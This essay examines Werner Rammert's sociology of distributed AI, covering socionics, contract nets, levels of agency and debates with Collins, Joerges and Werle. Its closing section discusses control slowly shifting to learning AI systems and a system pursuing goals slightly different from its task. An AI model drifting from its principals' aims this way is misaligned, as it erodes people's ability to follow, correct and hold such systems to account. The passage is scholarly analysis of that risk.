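An expert system of the 1980s usually held all its rules in one program. Distributed AI consists of several programs that divide a task and coordinate with one another. Scheuermann (2000), in *Menschliche und technische 'Agency'*, describes it as the third phase of AI research, after symbol processing and neural networks. In this phase, researchers took social groups as their model and asked how separate programs with different aims could reach a joint solution.

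One early answer was the contract net, a procedure from the 1980s that works like a call for tenders. Suppose a nursery has one program that inspects photographs of tomato leaves and several others that run the spreading machines. The first program finds a magnesium deficiency and announces to the others that bed four needs lime by Friday. Each program whose machine could do the job replies with a time and a cost. The first program compares the bids and awards the job, and the winner reports back when it has finished. No program needs a plan of the whole nursery, and a new machine can join by bidding.

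The sociologist Thomas Malsch saw an opening for his discipline here, and in 1995 he named the field between sociology and AI "socionics". The word is modelled on bionics, in which engineers borrow from living things. Malsch and colleagues argued in 1996 that engineers could likewise borrow from societies, which cope well with faults and repair themselves. They complained that researchers in distributed AI made up their own social models without reading any sociology and pictured society as a collection of calculating individuals.

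Rammert joined this programme with Hans-Dieter Burkhard, a computer scientist at Berlin's Humboldt University. In *Integration kooperationsfähiger Agenten in komplexen Organisationen*, Burkhard and Rammert (2000) proposed a system of software agents to help plan treatment in a large hospital. They define an agent as a unit that acts independently on behalf of another unit. They argue that a hospital that buys ordinary software must either force all its departments into one scheme, which they will resist, or reproduce its existing inconsistencies in the software. Staff get by with such inconsistencies through informal talks and temporary alliances. Ordinary software has no equivalent, but agents that negotiate on behalf of different departments might provide one. Burkhard and Rammert wanted to keep as much inconsistency as flexibility and acceptance required, and to impose only the uniformity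 needed for control and a common standard.

This was a research plan, so it contains no results from a hospital. The best evidence that such agents could cooperate came from football, where Burkhard's group had won the simulated league of the first robot football world championship in 1997 and come second in 1998. But Burkhard and Rammert chose the hospital because it lacks the fixed rules and single shared aim of a football team.

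### What connects the steps

Burkhard and Rammert themselves connect agents with expert systems. They warn that distributed AI could fail as the original expert systems had, if its developers misunderstood how people in organisations make decisions. They also mention two intensive studies in hospitals and six case studies of expert systems, although Rammert spoke of four in 2018. They report that both hospital systems failed because the developers had neglected the different social worlds of doctors and nurses and had not made them partners when introducing the systems. Rammert's 2018 account of the transplant clinic does not mention nurses. If the clinic was one of these two hospitals, the explanation from 2000 deserves more weight than it has had, because it was written much sooner after the fieldwork.

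In *Technik in Aktion*, Rammert also criticises technology genesis research, including his own. He says that because genesis researchers looked only at how people construct a technology, they tended to lose sight of what the finished object contributes and how it resists. He had earlier accused researchers who studied technology's effects of taking technology as given, but he now thought both schools made the mistake of treating technology and society as separate.

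Rammert gives the change in the technology itself as his reason for turning to distributed agency. He does not say in any of these texts that the failures of the 1990s led him to it. *Technik in Aktion* uses robots, software agents and aircraft as its examples, and does not discuss expert systems or cite *Wissensmaschinen*. Surgeons, programmers and a box of cards all had a part in the order of operations at the transplant clinic, but the link between this and the later theory is an inference from the cases.

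### Who flies the aircraft?

Rammert uses "distributed" in three senses, which he set out most clearly in his 2018 talk. Actions are socially distributed when several people or organisations contribute to them, or when institutions such as politics, business and science have to work together. Operations are technically distributed when several devices or programs share them, as the sensors, motors and control programs of a driverless car do. The third sense, the one meant in "distributed agency", covers social and technical distribution together.

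Rammert's main example is a flight, in which the pilot shares the work of flying the aircraft with other people and with programs. The co-pilot enters coordinates, the airline has chosen the route, and a controller on the ground corrects the altitude. Other people trained the crew and laid out the air corridors years before. For long stretches a program, the autopilot, keeps the aircraft on course, and other automatic systems help to determine height and distance. A description of a modern flight is wrong if it leaves out either the people or the programs.

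He calls such a mixture a constellation, meaning a loosely coupled set of people, organisations and technical systems that no one controls centrally. He avoids the usual term "sociotechnical system" because, he says, engineers take "system" to mean something they can regulate throughout. In a constellation the parts work side by side, adjust to one another within a fixed frame and pass tasks back and forth as the situation requires. Rammert contrasts this with the chain of command on a ship. In support he cites the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, who studied an American warship whose navigation system had failed. In Rammert's summary, the crew found a working method by overlapping and gradually improving their routines, without anyone planning it.

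The flight is a weaker example of this than Rammert suggests. Many people and devices contribute to it, but the captain has final authority on board. A busy road where driverless cars, cyclists and human drivers adjust to one another with nobody in charge fits his description better.

People in a constellation hand over tasks. To describe this, Rammert borrows the relation between principal and agent from economics and law. The principal gives an order and the agent carries it out, deciding how to do the job but having to stay within the principal's instructions. Rammert's model is the German *Prokura*, a power of attorney that allows an employee to sign binding contracts for a firm. He insists that someone who delegates a task to a software agent in this way gives up some power. The nursery owner who lets a program choose between bids no longer makes that choice, even if she wrote the conditions.

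### Degrees of action

In 2002 Rammert and the sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer edited a volume titled *Können Maschinen handeln?* ("Can Machines Act?"). They replaced this yes-or-no question with three levels of agency. On the lowest level, something acts if it makes a difference to what happens. On the middle level, it must also have been able to behave otherwise. The highest level requires intentions, meaning that one can explain and guide the behaviour by reference to aims and reasons.

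The transplant clinic's program reaches the lowest level because its ranking could change who was operated on first, but it does not reach the middle level because the same facts and rules always produced the same order. A present-day AI agent that books a journey reaches the middle level, since it can choose between a train and a flight and look for another route when a booking fails. People would naturally explain its choice by saying that it took the earlier train because the traveller had to arrive by noon. The agent may even write down such a reason and then follow it. It therefore reaches the highest level too, at least if an explanation by reasons is enough and consciousness is not required.

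In *Technik in Aktion* Rammert added a scale of five levels for technical activity, and illustrated four of them with drills.

| Level | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | People supply all the movement and control | Hand drill |
| Active | The device performs some operation by itself | Electric drill |
| Reactive | The device adapts to its surroundings in a simple way | Drill that senses hard concrete and switches to hammering |
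| Interactive | Several units find a solution by adjusting to one another | Tunnelling system whose parts jointly search for the best path |
| Transactive | The units reflect on how their own, others' and joint actions affect one another, and change ends and means themselves | Only human teams, as of 2003 |

Rammert thought the language of mechanics was adequate for the first levels. From the interactive level on, he found it more accurate to speak of agents, because the parts could respond to each other in more than one way and take earlier experience into account.

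On this scale the transplant program is active, because it drew conclusions by itself but needed somebody to type in the facts. A thermostat is reactive, one level higher, because it responds to the temperature of a room. The scale measures how much a device does without being told, not how intelligent it is, and by that measure the clinic's program was modest.

A single booking agent today is at least reactive, and a team of agents that divide up a job and check each other's work is interactive. Rammert reserved the transactive level for human teams, but that restriction is now in doubt. A team of agents can drop a failing plan, choose another method and redistribute the work, which meets the transactive criterion for means. Whether it can also change its ends is harder to judge. If the agents decide that arriving on time matters more than a cheap ticket, they may have changed the aim, or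 they may only have understood better what the traveller wanted.

The scale is weak at the interactive level, because a device's rating there depends on what one counts as a unit. Rammert's tunnelling machine qualifies as interactive because its sensors, motors and programs adjust to one another. By that standard, many devices he would call reactive might also qualify if one looked closely at their parts.

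### Collins, Joerges and Werle

In 1992, before socionics had a name, Harry Collins rejected its premise, writing that "neither regular science nor machines can model social life". He allowed an exception where people have already standardised their own behaviour, as on an assembly line. Many sociologists agreed with him. Malsch and colleagues list these sociologists' reasons, including that social facts can be stated only in natural language and that formal models miss how people reflect on their own relationships.

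Malsch and colleagues shared these doubts but found the verdict premature. Their main reply was that even if a computer model of society is bound to be false, it may still give computer scientists a useful idea. The metaphor of the mind had already led to important innovations in this way. Sociologists could therefore study what happens to a social concept as it is turned into a program, and leave open whether the program resembles society. They called this cautious approach "weak socionics".

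This works well as a defence of a research programme, but it does not refute Collins. A contract net can be an excellent way to share out computing jobs and still be a poor account of how firms award contracts. Technical progress has since weakened the sceptics' case more than this reply did. Language models work directly with natural language, so the first of the two reasons has lost most of its force. The second has lost less, because a program that describes a group's relationships fluently may still fail to predict what the group will do once its members have read the description.

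Bernward Joerges objected to how sociologists and philosophers posed the question of machine action. In *Prosopopoietische Systeme* (1995), a title that refers to giving a face to lifeless things, he thought it pointless to prove that machines can act before including them in a sociological account, since they take part in technical practice anyway. He thought sociologists should find out how people get machines to act, and how they draw and move the line between technical and social processes. He also said that no serious sociologist of technology had ever doubted that technology is social, and that the interesting question was in what way.

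Here he relied on Bruno Latour, who with Michel Callon had founded actor-network theory. Latour uses the same word, "actant", for people and things. In his best-known example, a person with a gun is a new, combined actant, and it makes little sense to ask whether the gun or the person does the killing. Rammert adopted Latour's idea of studying people and things together but kept a distinction between them. Burkhard and Rammert reserve the word "actor" for humans, who are capable of consciousness, and call programs "agents". In *Technik in Aktion* Rammert adds that Latour's term covers anything that can be the subject of a sentence, and so hides the differences in what things do. The levels are meant to restore those differences, so that Rammert can say that an autopilot does more than a door closer, which is difficult if both are simply actants.

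Raymund Werle set a stricter standard in *Technik als Akteur?* (2000). He starts from the usual social-science concept of an actor. An actor pursues goals fairly consistently and can choose suitable means under given opportunities and constraints. Organisations count as actors too, because people act on their behalf and outsiders attribute these actions to the organisation. Werle concludes that technology is not an actor but can be an "actor fiction". Someone who plays chess against a computer may treat it as if it had intentions, and this is enough to create a social situation, whatever goes on inside the machine.

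Rammert answers that he never claimed machines act as humans do. The payment is part of the same social action whether a bank clerk or a cash machine pays out the money. This answers only half of Werle's point, because Burkhard and Rammert also say that agents have a real capacity for action that does not depend on how anyone describes them. According to Werle, Rammert himself had distinguished people from machines quite firmly in 1998, holding that both can act by routine but only people can reflect.

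Werle's two tests are now harder to use against machines. An AI agent that compares routes, keeps to a budget and changes its plan after a setback chooses means strategically, and it usually holds to its goal. The goal came from the user, but an employee's goals often come from an employer, and an organisation's from its members. Denying that the agent is an actor requires a further criterion, such as consciousness or the ability to experience something, which sociologists don't normally apply to companies. The case for distributed agency requires only that the agent's contribution changes the outcome, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent is an actor.

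### Control and responsibility

In his 2018 talk, Rammert recalled that about twenty years earlier he had predicted that AI would become interactive, distributed and embodied. People now talk to AI systems daily, agents work in teams and driverless taxis carry passengers, so the forecast was good. He was less clear about where the machines' new abilities would come from. In 2003 he expected programs to gain freedom of action mainly because programmers would nest and link algorithms in more open ways. Today's agents get much more of that freedom from training on enormous amounts of data.

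In 2018 Rammert warned that control might gradually shift to AI, and learning was central to this warning. He expected that AI would certainly not seize control on its own authority, let alone consciously, as in science fiction films. Instead, people give a system a task and allow it to adjust its own rules. The better it adapts, the less they can follow its reasons. It then begins to supply the options and an assessment of each, so it has made most of the choice before anybody chooses a goal. Finally, people lose the knowledge they would need to intervene. All this could happen unnoticed while the system is still working on their behalf, and Rammert named convenience as one reason people might let it happen.

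Even expert systems, which could not learn, offer some early support for this. According to one of the Karlsruhe developers, the specialists soon stopped checking their program's results.

Rammert's confidence that AI will not take control by itself is harder to justify. He offered no argument for it, and it fits badly with the rest of what he said. If nobody can follow why a system has changed its rules, nobody can be sure the changes will always serve the person who gave the order. A system without conscious ambition could still fail to serve that person if it had learned to pursue something slightly different from its task.

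Rammert wanted designers to decide case by case which activities to give to people, machines and programs, and how much freedom each should have. In *Technik in Aktion* he had rejected the view that people should keep as much control as possible. He called it as blind as the engineers' habit of automating away every human intervention, and asked his readers to imagine an emergency brake in an aircraft. Deciding case by case is sensible, but it requires somebody with an overview and the power to decide, and by definition a constellation has no such centre.

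The same difficulty affects responsibility. Rammert said that when many people and programs bring about an action together, it is hardly possible to assign responsibility for its consequences to any single one of them. Joerges had already noticed in the 1990s that engineers and lawyers were having more and more trouble assigning responsibility in systems that combine people and machines. Rammert recommended only a closer analysis of who holds which power in a given constellation.

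His own comparison with the *Prokura* suggests a firmer answer. Under German commercial law, a firm is generally bound by the contracts its authorised signatory makes, even if the signatory has ignored internal limits on what to sign. The other party does not have to find out who in the firm decided what. A legislator could treat AI agents similarly and make whoever deploys one liable for what it does, however many programs were involved. That would leave open who is morally to blame, but an injured person would know whom to sue.
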